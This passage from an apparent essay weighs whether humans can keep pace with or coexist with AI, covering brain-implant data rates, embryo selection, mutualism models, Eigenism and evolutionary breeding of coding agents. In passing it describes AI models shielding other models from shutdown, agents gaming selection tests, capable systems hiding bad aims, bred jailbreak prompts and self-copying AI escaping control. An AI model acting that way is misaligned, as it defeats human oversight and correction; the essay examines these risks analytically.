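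Its rival Synchron avoids opening the skull. Surgeons pass a mesh tube with electrodes through the jugular vein until it rests in a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. This is less invasive, but the electrodes have to pick up signals through the vessel wall. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) reports that ten people have received the first version, one of whom has used it for over five years. In the first year, the device caused no deaths or lasting increases in disability among the ten. In November 2026 Synchron paused enrolling patients for its second version because of a problem with the lead between the electrodes and the implanted electronics. The company says it has found no safety risk and that the FDA did not ask for the pause.

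Other groups are trying to restore speech. Paradromics, a Texas company, reported in September 2026 on its first long-term participant, a woman in her sixties with motor neuron disease who received its implant in June. It said she had used the device to choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren on the phone. It also reported distinct patterns of brain activity for attempted and imagined speech. Michigan Medicine plans to follow her for six years.

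One man with ALS has used a system developed by researchers at the University of California, Davis for much longer. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that he used it independently every day for two years and works full time.

These are impressive results for people who had lost the ability to type or speak, but they come from a few dozen people and mostly from companies describing their own products. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviews the published studies and finds complications that include wound problems and neurological effects of surgery. Studies sometimes count the same people, and long-term monitoring is incomplete, so Tu does not conclude that any design is generally safe. A paralysed person may reasonably accept that uncertainty to be able to speak, but a healthy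 person who wants to answer emails faster has much less reason to accept it.

Merge Labs, the start-up that Altman co-founded, hopes to avoid implant surgery. In January 2026 it announced a plan to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in brain tissue, though this is still a research aim. The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* cites a valuation of $850 million, and the blog post *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026) adds that OpenAI led an investment. Altman therefore has a financial interest in the merge he comments on.

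### Counting bits

To compare people with AI systems, we need a common unit. For cursor control, researchers usually ask the person to select highlighted squares in a grid. If the grid has *N* squares and the person makes *C* correct and *E* wrong selections in *t* seconds, the rate is

B = log₂(N − 1) × (C − E) / t

On a grid of 900 squares, each correct selection conveys about 9.8 bits. Arbaugh's 8.0 bits per second would equal about 49 correct selections a minute, with no mistakes.

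Text needs a different calculation because much of it is predictable. Anyone who reads "the United States of" can guess the next word, so that word carries little information. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries about one bit per character. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2025) uses this figure and five characters per word, so a typist working at 120 words per minute produces 10 bits per second. For any other speed, the rate in bits per second is the number of words per minute divided by 12.

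| Activity | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing with an implant, 2026 academic trial | 22 | 1.8 |
| Typing with an implant, Neuralink's best | 40 | 3.3 |
| Fast typing by hand | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's target for speech | 140 | 12 |
| Talking | 160 | 13 |
| Silent reading | 240 | 20 |
| One chatbot producing 400 characters a second | 4,800 | 400 |

The first row comes from *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), in which the faster of two participants had a word error rate of 1.6%. The last row is an illustration, since a chatbot's speed depends on the model and the hardware. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), Coupé and colleagues give a higher figure for speech, about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. They assumed that listeners predict each syllable only from the one before it, which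 raises the estimate of information per syllable.

By either count, a single chatbot produces text at least ten times as fast as a person talks and about twenty times as fast as a person can read. One user can run a hundred copies at once, which together produce 40,000 bits per second. These figures measure the amount of text, not its quality, and all 400 characters a chatbot produces each second could be nonsense. But if keeping pace with AI means exchanging information at close to its speed, Neuralink's target for speech is too slow, because it would let a paralysed user communicate only about as fast as a talkative person does now.

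More ambitious forecasts have the same problem. *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) describes a morning in 2027 when a headband turns vague thoughts into instructions for AI agents. Three ten-second glances at a screen become 48 words of instructions. That is 96 words a minute, which is slower than talking, so the device would not make the user any faster. It would save effort, since the user never has to put the thought into words, and that could be a very pleasant way to work.

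A language model can also increase the number of words a user produces without increasing what the user contributes. Synchron has used OpenAI's models to suggest replies, so that a user can pick one instead of spelling out their own. Choosing among four equally likely suggestions conveys two bits of information, even if the chosen reply is twenty words long, and the model supplies the rest.

### The channel or the brain

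Zheng and Meister think the bottleneck is the brain, not the thumbs as Musk's argument assumes. They estimate that people process roughly 10 bits per second in activities as different as typing, playing video games and solving Rubik's cubes, while the senses take in about a billion. Tasks that barely involve the hands are not much faster. The order of a shuffled pack of cards contains about 226 bits, so a memory champion who learns it in 13 seconds absorbs about 17 bits per second. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest he could use a telephone instead.

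Neuralink's own results support the same conclusion. Arbaugh got close to the speed of a mouse with four fifths of his electrodes not working. If the number of electrodes were what limited him, he should have been much slower. The fastest participants have gone slightly above the usual range for a mouse. It would be good evidence for Musk if later ones reached 30 or 40 bits per second on the same test, but nobody has reported scores close to that.

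Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025), in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, object that the figure of 10 bits per second leaves out the rapid, mostly unconscious control of the body, such as the corrections that stop someone from falling over. This seems right, and an implant might well use such signals to move a robotic arm smoothly. But the objection gives less support to the argument for merging, which needs people to form and judge ideas faster.

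The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised most of these doubts in *Superintelligence* (2014), before Neuralink existed. He expected that infection, bleeding and displaced electrodes would put off healthy people, who could get most of the benefits from a device outside the body. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the brain has specialised regions for interpreting them, so people don't need an implant to take in data faster. Bostrom also argued that people could not simply download knowledge or swap thoughts, because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

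The trials have weakened the medical objection, although the first patient did have displaced electrodes. A non-surgical device would remove much of that objection. The point about formats is also weaker now, because decoders can learn an individual's patterns from quite small amounts of data. The academic typing system needed as few as 30 sentences. But decoding a finger movement is much easier than decoding someone's understanding of tax law, and writing that understanding into another brain would be harder still. Neuralink's planned implant for blind people, which would stimulate the visual cortex, is expected to give low-resolution vision at first.

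Kurzweil's version of merging could avoid the bottleneck. If extra artificial cortex did some of the thinking, the biological brain would not have to send or receive everything the system processed, just as the part of your brain that recognises faces does not send every step of its work to the rest. No existing device does this. Even if one did, the slower biological part would limit the speed of the whole, as in any system that combines fast and slow parts. Suppose a job takes ten hours, and a person has to do one hour of it. However fast the AI becomes, the job will still take at least an hour, so the pair can never be more than ten times faster. An AI working alone has no such limit. The pair can keep up only by giving the AI more of the person's share, and at some point it becomes doubtful whether the person is still taking part.

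Perhaps people do not need to match AI's speed. A head of state also has an output of about 10 bits per second but can run a country, because setting goals and judging results takes far less information than doing the work. This is close to Licklider's division of labour, and I think it is a more plausible hope than matching AI's speed.

It does depend on staff who carry out instructions faithfully and report honestly. A keyboard is enough if AI systems do the same, but an implant gives unfaithful or dishonest systems more direct access to the user's brain.

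### Changing the brain itself

If the brain is the bottleneck, another option is to improve it. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, define enhancement broadly enough to include education, caffeine and computer software as well as drugs and genetic changes. As a rule of thumb, they expect biomedical methods to improve performance on a typical test by perhaps 10 to 20%, and they think that training and working with machines can achieve more.

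Evolution gives a reason to expect little from simple cognitive enhancements. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and Sandberg ask why, if a simple change would make people cleverer without drawbacks, evolution has not already made it. Sometimes there is a good answer. For example, the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which mattered more when food was scarce, so a drug that improved thinking by making the brain use more energy might be worthwhile now. When there is no such answer, they suggest suspecting a hidden drawback.

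Embryo selection could have larger effects. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos, and a clinic can test each one's DNA and implant the one with the highest predicted intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated the gain as

gain = σ × m(n)

where σ is the spread of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos, and *m(n)* is how far the best of *n* embryos lies above the average, measured in units of that spread. They took σ to be 7.5 points. The best of two embryos would then gain 4.2 points on average, the best of ten 11.5, and the best of a hundred 18.8. Ten times as many embryos does not give anything like ten times the gain.

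The figure of 7.5 assumes that scientists can identify nearly all the relevant genetic differences, which they could not do in 2014 and still cannot. The gain is proportional to the square root of the variation that a genetic score explains, so a score that explained a tenth as much would reduce a gain of 11.5 points to 3.6. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani and colleagues (2019) calculated an average gain of about 2.5 points with the technology of the time. They also found that, in real families with many children, the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest.

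The scores partly reflect family background. Selzam and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction*, found that scores for cognitive traits predicted differences between families better than differences between siblings. Embryos from one couple are siblings, so estimates from the general population are likely to be too high. Better scores will raise the gains, but the 2014 figures are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of the actual gains.

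Even the largest possible gain from embryo selection would not help anyone keep pace with AI, because dozens of new models could appear before the child grew up. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a faster method, in which scientists would turn the stem cells of a selected embryo into eggs and sperm, combine them into new embryos and repeat. Ten rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos might add as much as 130 IQ points, though nobody knows whether the gains would keep adding up so far outside the normal human range. The final embryo would still have to grow up and be educated. A child born today would turn twenty in 2046, and Kurzweil expects people to have merged with their machines by 2045.

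## A shared society of humans and AI without merging

Humans and AI could also form one civilisation by sharing an economy, laws and long-term projects while keeping their own bodies, minds and lines of descent. The Santa Fe Institute observes that people usually picture AI either dominating humans or serving them as a tool. In a shared society, AI systems would instead be partners with some standing of their own.

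A shared society without merging avoids the slow human brains and slow human generations that hold back a merger. But humans and AI would not reproduce jointly, which is what ties together the interests of partners in a composite organism. They would need another reason to keep cooperating, especially once one of them is much more capable.

### 碳硅共生 and the Chinese proposals

The phrase "carbon-silicon symbiosis" matches the Chinese 碳硅共生 (*tàn guī gòngshēng*) word for word. The last two characters mean "living together", and Chinese biologists use them for symbiosis.

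Guo Yike, provost of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, published the book *碳硅纪元* ("The Carbon-Silicon Era") in July 2026. Guo told 王 and 杨 (2026), in *在碳硅纪元重新定义“生而为人”*, that human and machine intelligence have the same physical basis and mathematical form. Both compare predictions with observations, and either revise the prediction, which is learning, or change the world to fit it, which is action. Guo thinks symbiosis will last if each finds a niche where the other cannot replace it. Machines would do more of the work, and people would decide what is worth doing.

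These two ideas fit together badly. Species that live in the same way tend to compete hardest, and differences between them let them share a habitat. If machine intelligence has the same form as ours, it is hard to see why judging what is valuable should remain a human speciality. Guo notes that human thought depends on a body, emotions and social relations, which language models still lack. But that difference may not outlast the next design, which makes it a weak basis for a shared civilisation.

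In *从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会*, 王 and 马, two philosophers at Xiamen University, contrast a society with one kind of intelligent being with a society that has several. They use evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that a society with several kinds could be harmonious, which is a weaker claim than predicting that it will be.

The investment blog post *6.16商业观察：碳基与硅基的共生之道的现实路径* (彬哥投资, 2026) lists four grades of symbiosis (instrumental, physiological, cognitive and existential) and places the present between the first two. It also describes a proposal to include an index of humanity's long-term prosperity in the reward that AI systems maximise, so that they could gain reward only by keeping human creativity alive. An AI system trained this way would be rewarded for a high index, which is not quite the same as prosperity. Someone would also have to stop later developers from removing the index.

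Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI scientist, advocates co-alignment, in which humans and AI adapt to each other in a symbiotic society. As 彬哥投资 summarises his argument, mathematics cannot guarantee that AI is absolutely safe, so developers should give it moral and altruistic motives instead of relying on outside supervision alone. The writer Zhang Xiaoyu proposes a contract between civilisations. A contract does not require AI to be kind, but something has to make the stronger party keep it when that party would benefit from breaking it. Zeng's approach needs no enforcement if the AI's altruism is real, but this is hard to check.

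### A balance between two populations

The simplest mathematical model of mutualism has one equation for each partner. Let *x* be the scale of human activity and *y* the scale of AI activity, measured so that each would settle at 1 if it were alone:

x′ = x(1 − x + ay)

y′ = y(1 − y + bx)

Here *x′* and *y′* are growth rates, *a* is how much humans gain from AI, and *b* is how much AI gains from humans. The terms −x and −y inside the brackets represent crowding, as each population runs short of land, energy or chips.

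Growth stops when both brackets equal zero, so that x = 1 + ay and y = 1 + bx. Solving the two together gives

x = (1 + a)/(1 − ab) and y = (1 + b)/(1 − ab)

If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, each population settles at 1.5/0.75 = 2, twice what it would reach alone. If *b* is 0, humans still gain from AI and settle at 1.5, but AI settles at 1 whether or not there are any humans.

That one-sided balance is stable in the model, but the model assumes that AI keeps helping people when it gets nothing back and never competes with them for land or electricity.

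The balance exists only while *ab* is less than 1. One extra unit of AI supports *a* extra units of human activity, which in turn support *ab* extra units of AI. The cycle repeats, but each round is smaller than the last, so the effect dies away. With *a* and *b* both at 0.9, each population settles at 10, and with both at 0.99, each settles at 100. When both are 1, two equal populations gain from each other exactly what they lose to crowding, so each follows x′ = x and grows exponentially without limit. Above 1, growth is faster still, and the formulas for the balance give negative numbers.

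No real population grows forever, so at that point the model must be leaving out some limit, such as energy. It would then matter a lot which partner reached the limit first.

### What AI needs from people

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) presents a much larger model along these lines. Chakraborty argues that obedience is a poor basis for living with AI, because human instructions are often incomplete and conflict with one another. Chakraborty instead proposes conditional mutualism under governance, a relationship that benefits both sides as long as institutions keep it fair and reversible.

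On this account, AI systems have a reason to cooperate with people because they depend on them for data, energy, maintenance, testing, legal permission and public acceptance. They do not have to care about anyone, any more than a bee has to care about a flower. However, some of these dependencies are less secure than others. Robots could take over maintenance, and legal permission matters only to a system that people or other machines can force to obey the law.

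The model tracks the physical resources, trust and social legitimacy of every person and every AI system, and also how far each AI system has developed. The whole society moves in whichever direction most quickly raises a score:

J = αS + βU + γR + δD − λC

*S* stands for safety, *U* for mutual benefit, *R* for reversibility, *D* for AI's freedom to develop and *C* for conflict. The Greek letters are weights. Chakraborty proves that the society will reach the same equilibrium from any starting point if the forces that damp change, including governance, are stronger than the mutual benefits that amplify it. This condition serves the same purpose as requiring *ab* to be less than 1.

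Chakraborty then ran a simplified version from 1,225 starting points, which varied in how developed AI was and how strong governance was. Of these runs, 52.5% ended in coexistence, 40.5% in AI domination, and 7% in a state where neither side benefited much. Starting with highly developed AI was the main cause of domination. In a separate comparison, removing governance cut an index of coexistence from 0.991 to 0.320. Very strict governance prevented domination but still lowered the index to 0.352, because AI developed too little to be much use.

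These percentages do not measure the chance that AI will dominate, because Chakraborty chose the parameters to illustrate the theory and did not estimate them from any real society. The theorem is not reassuring here either, because it guarantees a single resting point and the simulated society had three.

A bigger problem is that everyone in the model moves together towards a higher joint score, so no AI system, company or government pursues its own ends at the others' expense. The full version also averages how much each partner needs the other. If an AI system gives a person everything they want and needs nothing from them (*b* = 0), the pair scores about one half and the equations treat both as benefiting, which hides the case people should worry about. The simulations treat the two needs separately, and in them coexistence breaks down when the benefits become lopsided. Chakraborty acknowledges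 that the model leaves out strategic behaviour, hidden information and deliberate deception.

### Attachment to particular people

People look after their children without needing anything from them, and AI might be given a similar reason to look after people. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, starts from the fact that an AI system can be copied, paused or split, so it has no obvious boundary that tells it what counts as itself. He proposes treating identity as a pattern of information that other beings carry to different degrees. An agent with pattern *u* should then try to maximise

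Sᵤ = Σ cᵤ(i) × w(i)

where *w(i)* is the wellbeing of a being *i*, and *cᵤ(i)* is its connectedness, the share of the pattern that it carries. A pure egoist gives itself a connectedness of 1 and everyone else 0. A utilitarian gives everyone the same.

To calculate connectedness, Hendrycks divides the credit for each piece of information equally among all who carry it. Suppose an AI system's pattern contains 1,000 units of information. It shares 900 of them, such as its knowledge of English, with millions of other systems. The other 100 come from ten years of working with one woman. They both remember 60 of these. Only she remembers the other 40, which still count as part of the AI's pattern because a pattern can extend into other people. She gets half the credit for the 60 and all of it for the 40, so her connectedness is 70/1,000, or 0.07.

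This is why Hendrycks regards personalisation and privacy as safety measures. If a company trained a thousand other systems on the pair's conversations, her share of the 60 units would almost vanish and her connectedness would drop to about 0.04. A single model that serves hundreds of millions of people in the same way would be attached to none of them. If many AI systems were each attached to somebody, an attack on humanity would harm people those systems regard as parts of themselves, so the systems would have a reason to resist it.

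But the formula protects people less well than it seems to. Suppose the woman dies. The AI system still has the 60 units they both remembered and now gets full credit for them, so the pattern loses only the 40 that she alone carried. If the system had recorded all 100, her connectedness would have been 0.05, and her death would have transferred that 0.05 to the AI. The total would not change if the two had been equally well off. Hendrycks uses the same reasoning to argue that deleting spare copies of an AI is no great loss, just as someone could shred 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet* without destroying the play.

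An AI system with a perfect memory of its companion would therefore have the least to lose, and many people would want an assistant with such a memory. One possible reply is that the companion would have gone on to create new shared experiences. Another is that Hendrycks offers a variant of the formula that gives extra protection to people whom nobody could reconstruct. But he also urges people to preserve their writings, relationship histories and biological samples so that a future society could restore them, and the better they do this, the more replaceable they become.

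A further difficulty is that strangers count for very little. In Hendrycks's illustrative estimates for a typical person, a close AI companion has a connectedness of 0.070, not far below a spouse at 0.093. All 7.8 billion foreign strangers together come to 0.0049, so one AI companion counts for about fourteen times as much as all of them combined. An AI system with similar attachments might defend its own human companion fiercely and care very little about anyone else's. People with no AI companion would have to rely on general rules against harming others, which Hendrycks thinks self-interested agents would support because they benefit from living under them.

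He also argues that a community has no reason to replace itself with a vast number of barely happy AI systems. Newcomers who share only general knowledge with the community would take some of the credit for that knowledge from people who are better off, which lowers the total. But if the newcomers were happier than the people, the same calculation would favour adding them, and Hendrycks raises the possibility that digital minds will be easier to keep happy.

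All this assumes that AI systems have interests and will come to value connected wellbeing. Hendrycks predicts that highly capable systems will converge on this value, and cites experiments in which AI models acted to protect other models from being shut down. This is some evidence that an AI system's concern can extend beyond itself, but the models were protecting other AI systems, so the results could just as easily be read as a warning.

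### Keeping people in the research

Developers could try to keep people involved in making AI, rather than give it a motive to stay with them. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) criticise the goal of AI that improves itself without human help. They would rather build AI that is good at doing AI research with people. Humans and AI would choose problems, design tests, run experiments and study the failures together, and both would become more capable in the process. Weston and Foerster call the hoped-for result co-superintelligence.

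Laboratories would have to measure how well a model collaborates on research and train it to do better, as they have done with coding. Weston and Foerster expect this collaboration to be faster than full automation, because people and AI are good at different things and AI is not yet ready to do all the research alone. They also expect it to be safer, since people who take part at every step have more chances to notice problems and change direction.

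The plan assumes less about AI's motives than the other two. Weston and Foerster accept that AI may have the wrong aims and treat this as one of the problems for humans and AI to work on together. They suggest, for example, that models fall for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round their safety rules) because they are not capable enough to recognise them, so more capable models could help fix the weakness. This is reasonable for mistakes of understanding but works much less well for bad aims, because a more capable system with bad aims would also be better at hiding them from the people and AIs it works with.

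Weston and Foerster want humans to remain a necessary part of all kinds of decisions, but they also expect AI to surpass humans at every measurable task by a large margin. Once that happens, people will be necessary only where a rule requires them. The human share of the work will then limit how fast it can be done, as in the job that could never take less than an hour, and a laboratory that drops its human researchers will move faster than one that keeps them. Co-improvement will therefore no longer be the quickest route. It is also meant to produce a superintelligence that can improve itself, so it is better understood as a plan for getting there safely than as a description of a lasting society.

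### Whether selection would keep AI helpful

In the two-equation model, *a* and *b* are fixed, but *a* depends on how AI systems behave, and selection can change that behaviour. A stable balance between the two populations in the model therefore does not show that the behaviour it depends on will survive.

Suppose there are two kinds of AI. The first behaves in an aligned way, which benefits humans but lowers the AI's own growth rate by, say, 0.1. The second does nothing for humans. Both gain equally from human society, with *b* = 0.5 as before. The human and AI populations start near their balance of 2 and 2, and only 1% of AI systems are unhelpful. The ratio of helpful to unhelpful systems shrinks by about 10% per unit of time, whatever the sizes of the two populations, so the unhelpful ones become the majority after about 46 units. A unit is the time a small population takes to grow about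 2.7-fold on its own, which could be short for software.

The helpful systems eventually die out because each grows more slowly than its unhelpful neighbours, even though AI as a whole ends up worse off than it started. Humans fall back to 1, and AI settles at 1.5. Lo and Zhao use an evolutionary model to examine whether AI's need for humans could prevent this.

Chakraborty relies mainly on institutions. Developers, the organisations that use AI, regulators and the public would each watch for different failures, so that no single weak point could bring down the whole arrangement. The model shows how this might work if people withhold some of their support from unhelpful systems. Reducing *b* for those systems by more than 0.05, only a tenth of the support people provide, makes them lose more than they save by not helping, at least while human activity stays near 2. But people have to be able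 to tell which systems are helpful, and they must still have something that AI needs, because when *b* is zero they have no support to withhold.

Reversibility is meant to deal with mistakes. Chakraborty recommends that AI systems prefer actions that people can pause or undo, with humans available to hear appeals and make the final decision where errors would be serious. This is sensible, but the more the whole relationship succeeds, the more humans lose by reversing it. In the model, switching off AI cuts human activity from 2 to 1 when *a* and *b* are 0.5, and from 10 to 1 when they are 0.9. A society that would lose nine tenths of its activity will be very reluctant to switch AI off.

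A contract between civilisations would need an incentive to keep it, and Hendrycks expects AI systems to supply one by policing one another through reputation. A system that abandons humans as soon as they become weak would show other systems that its commitments last only while its partners are strong. Every advanced model eventually becomes outdated, so each has reason to support a rule against discarding the weak. Future societies could enforce the rule by refusing to restore or support anyone with a record of breaking it.

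Reputation would protect humans only if AI systems see humans and outdated AI models as the same kind of partner. People who sell a horse when they buy a car don't get a reputation for betraying their colleagues. AI systems might likewise distinguish partners that could one day be useful or dangerous from those that could not, and neglect humans while still trusting each other. Hendrycks concedes that reputation is rarely an absolute deterrent.

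He also argues that agents attached to particular others can survive competition, because they help those close to them and waste little help on free riders. He compares this to kin selection, in which animals help relatives who share their genes. But kin selection works because the relatives are likely to carry the genes that cause the helping. A woman who has spent ten years with an AI system remembers it but does not carry the weights that make it loyal, so helping her does not by itself produce more loyal AI systems. It would if she, or people like her, decided which systems to copy.

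## Humans as breeders of AI: the case that control can last

In the breeder scenario, people decide which AI systems to copy, much as farmers decide which plants and animals to breed. This could overcome helpful AI's disadvantage in the two-population model, where helping people lowered a system's growth rate by 0.1. If developers' choices favour helpful systems by more than 0.1, those systems spread and the unhelpful ones die out.

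Müller and colleagues consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe than the ecosystem scenario, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich are more optimistic. They regard today's AI as domesticated and see no good reason to expect market competition to change that.

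### What people already breed

Programmers have bred software since the 1960s with genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions to a problem, keep the best, and vary or combine them to make the next generation. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this often works better than deliberate design when there are too many possible combinations to check. AI developers now use similar methods on several parts of an AI system.

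The prompt, the written instructions that a model receives, is the part of an AI system that takes the fewest resources to breed. *GEPA* (2025) describes a method where a language model reads a record of how a prompt performed, identifies what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. The method keeps the best prompts for each problem, so a prompt that is mediocre overall can still have descendants if it handles one hard case well. On one small model, the method did up to 20% better than a standard form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and needed as few as one thirty-fifth as many trial runs. The average gain over six tasks was 6%.

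Researchers also breed whole models. The Japanese company Sakana AI merges the weights of existing models and uses evolution to find the best way to combine them. Sakana AI's *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* describes the aim as an ecosystem of specialised models. In Müller and colleagues' terms, this is still breeding, because the company's researchers run the selection.

Even the rules by which a model learns can evolve. The AutoML-Zero project rediscovered some central ideas of machine learning by evolving short programs from basic mathematical operations. The Brighter Side of News also mentions researchers who bred prompts to get round models' safety rules, so breeders do not always select for good behaviour.

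### A full cycle in the Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) bred coding agents, programs that let a language model read, write and run code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for AI systems, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead.

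They started with one agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The language model inside the agent never changed, and only the code around it evolved. In the main experiment, each of the 80 rounds had four steps:

1. Software chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high test scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studied the records of its own test, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its code, which produced a new agent.
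3. The new agent attempted 10 tasks from SWE-bench, a test that involves fixing faults in real software. If it could still edit code, it attempted 50 more. An agent that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two went on to another 140.
4. The new agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. The software discarded the rest.

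A simplified version of the rule in the first step would divide each agent's score by one plus its number of offspring. An agent that scores 50% and has four offspring would then get 0.1, while one that scores 30% and has none would get 0.3 and be three times as likely to become the next parent. The experimenters wanted to give promising but neglected agents a chance, and the rule also makes it harder for one successful line to take over.

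The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% in about two weeks. In a second run, on a test with several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores are low by today's standards, but the improvement came entirely from the evolved code. The later agents could edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and could try a task several times and have a model pick the best attempt. These changes also helped when the agents ran on other models. With a newer language model, the original agent solved 19% of tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%.

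The archive was important. When the experimenters instead built only on the latest agent, one bad change made further progress harder. The best agent's ancestors included two that had scored worse than their own parents, and a breeder who kept only improvements would have discarded them.

Newer systems use more sophisticated breeding methods. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rates an agent partly by how its descendants perform, as dairy farmers rate a bull by his daughters' milk. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares how different agents approached the same task to find which inherited traits account for the different results. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), agents in a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to make modifications.

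Müller and colleagues think methods like the Darwin Gödel Machine are moving closer to the ecosystem scenario, since the agents also get better at improving themselves. Boudry replies that humans chose both tests and that an agent's offspring depend on its score. Boudry is right about this experiment, because Zhang and colleagues kept the selection rule out of the agents' reach, ran everything in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and recorded every change.

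But the experimenters controlled the process only through a rule, a test and the ability to stop the run, and did not approve each new agent before it reproduced. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the test leaves out safety, the process could amplify unwanted behaviour over many generations. An agent that gained points by exploiting a flaw in the test would have as many offspring as one that gained them by coding well.

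### Domestic and feral animals

Biologists usually call an animal population domestic if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly pass this test, because most choose their own mates. Animals that escape human control and breed freely are feral. *The Selfish Machine* applies the same test to AI.

Boudry and Friederich use dogs as a counterexample to Dan Hendrycks's 2023 argument that natural selection would make AI selfish and hungry for power. Breeders made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions, so those conditions alone do not determine whether selection will produce selfish creatures. The result also depends on who selects and what they want.

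By this test, AI is domestic. People decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. Developers built GPT-5; it did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition in the wild and imperfect copying. Customers want AI that does what they ask, and developers retrain models that behave badly. *The Selfish Machine* quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects systems with "even a slight edge in serving us better" to multiply with each generation.

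For Boudry and Friederich, domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Some people bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill. That AI would be domesticated in their sense as long as the army controlled its reproduction.

They also argue that competition between companies need not make AI more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators punish carelessness. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and even its developers understand its workings poorly. But farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. They sometimes got nasty surprises, such as poisonous potatoes, but they still chose which ones to breed.

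Competition improves safety when buyers can recognise a dangerous product. A poisonous potato makes people ill soon after they eat it, and a plane crash is obvious. Competition protects people much less when an AI system has a fault that stays hidden until millions rely on the system.

Buyers may also choose AI that is bad for them. The engineer Eric Drexler, in *The Resource Frame*, agrees that selecting AI for usefulness resembles breeding domestic animals, but worries about AI that becomes extremely good at pleasing people. Social media companies have already selected software for its ability to hold attention, and the results include addiction and polarisation. Human control over copying therefore does not guarantee mutualism, because people can breed an AI system that harms them and keep copying it because they enjoy using it.

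No single authority controls the breeding, since anyone can modify an openly released model. Boudry points out that thousands of independent breeders also produced our dogs and crops, often without much planning. He thinks variety makes it less likely that all AI will evolve towards one selfish type. That is plausible for the typical AI system, but a single careless breeder could let one escape. If 1,000 developers each had an independent 0.1% chance per year of releasing an AI system that copies itself, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did so within a year.

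### Where AI lies in Darwinian space

Boudry and Friederich use an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith to support the comparison with domestic animals. In 2009, he proposed placing evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", a kind of graph with several dimensions. Populations in one corner are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, while others meet the conditions only marginally. Most computer viruses are marginal because they multiply without mutating. Empires are also marginal because they grow and compete but have no clear offspring.

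The dimensions include how accurately parents are copied, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Boudry and Friederich also consider where traits come from and whether anyone directs the process. Four of these contrasts matter most for AI:

| | Typical wild animals | Current AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Largely deliberate design |
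| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, as developers borrow ideas |
| Selection | Blind | By people with some foresight |

Each difference weakens the Darwinian process. If rivals can copy a useful feature within months, the lineage that first had it gains little lasting advantage. If engineers redesign a system from scratch, traits that built up over earlier generations may disappear. Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to the last row, because people with foresight can select against selfishness even when it would help an AI system spread.

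AI as a whole probably differs greatly from a Darwinian population, but particular methods can come much closer to one. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent has one parent, inherits its code and usually adds one feature. The agents direct their own variation, but they differ from a wild population mainly because humans chose the test used to select them. If developers automate more of their research in this way, the case for lasting control will depend increasingly on how good these tests are.

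Selection can also be deliberate without being under human control. *The Selfish Machine* suggests that very advanced AI systems might plan their own evolution, and argues that they would have no reason to leave it to a process as clumsy as natural selection. This is a good answer to Hendrycks's claim that blind selection will make AI selfish. It gives less support to the breeder scenario, because AI would then be the breeder, and humans would have lost control of its reproduction even if it was not evolving by natural selection.

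### Whether AI has goals

A breeder's job is easier if the stock does not want to escape. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that people use the word "goal" for two things. An evolved animal has drives that serve its own survival and reproduction, and it cannot set them aside. An AI system has a narrow, assigned target, with no sense of self or wish to continue, and does nothing unless someone asks it to.

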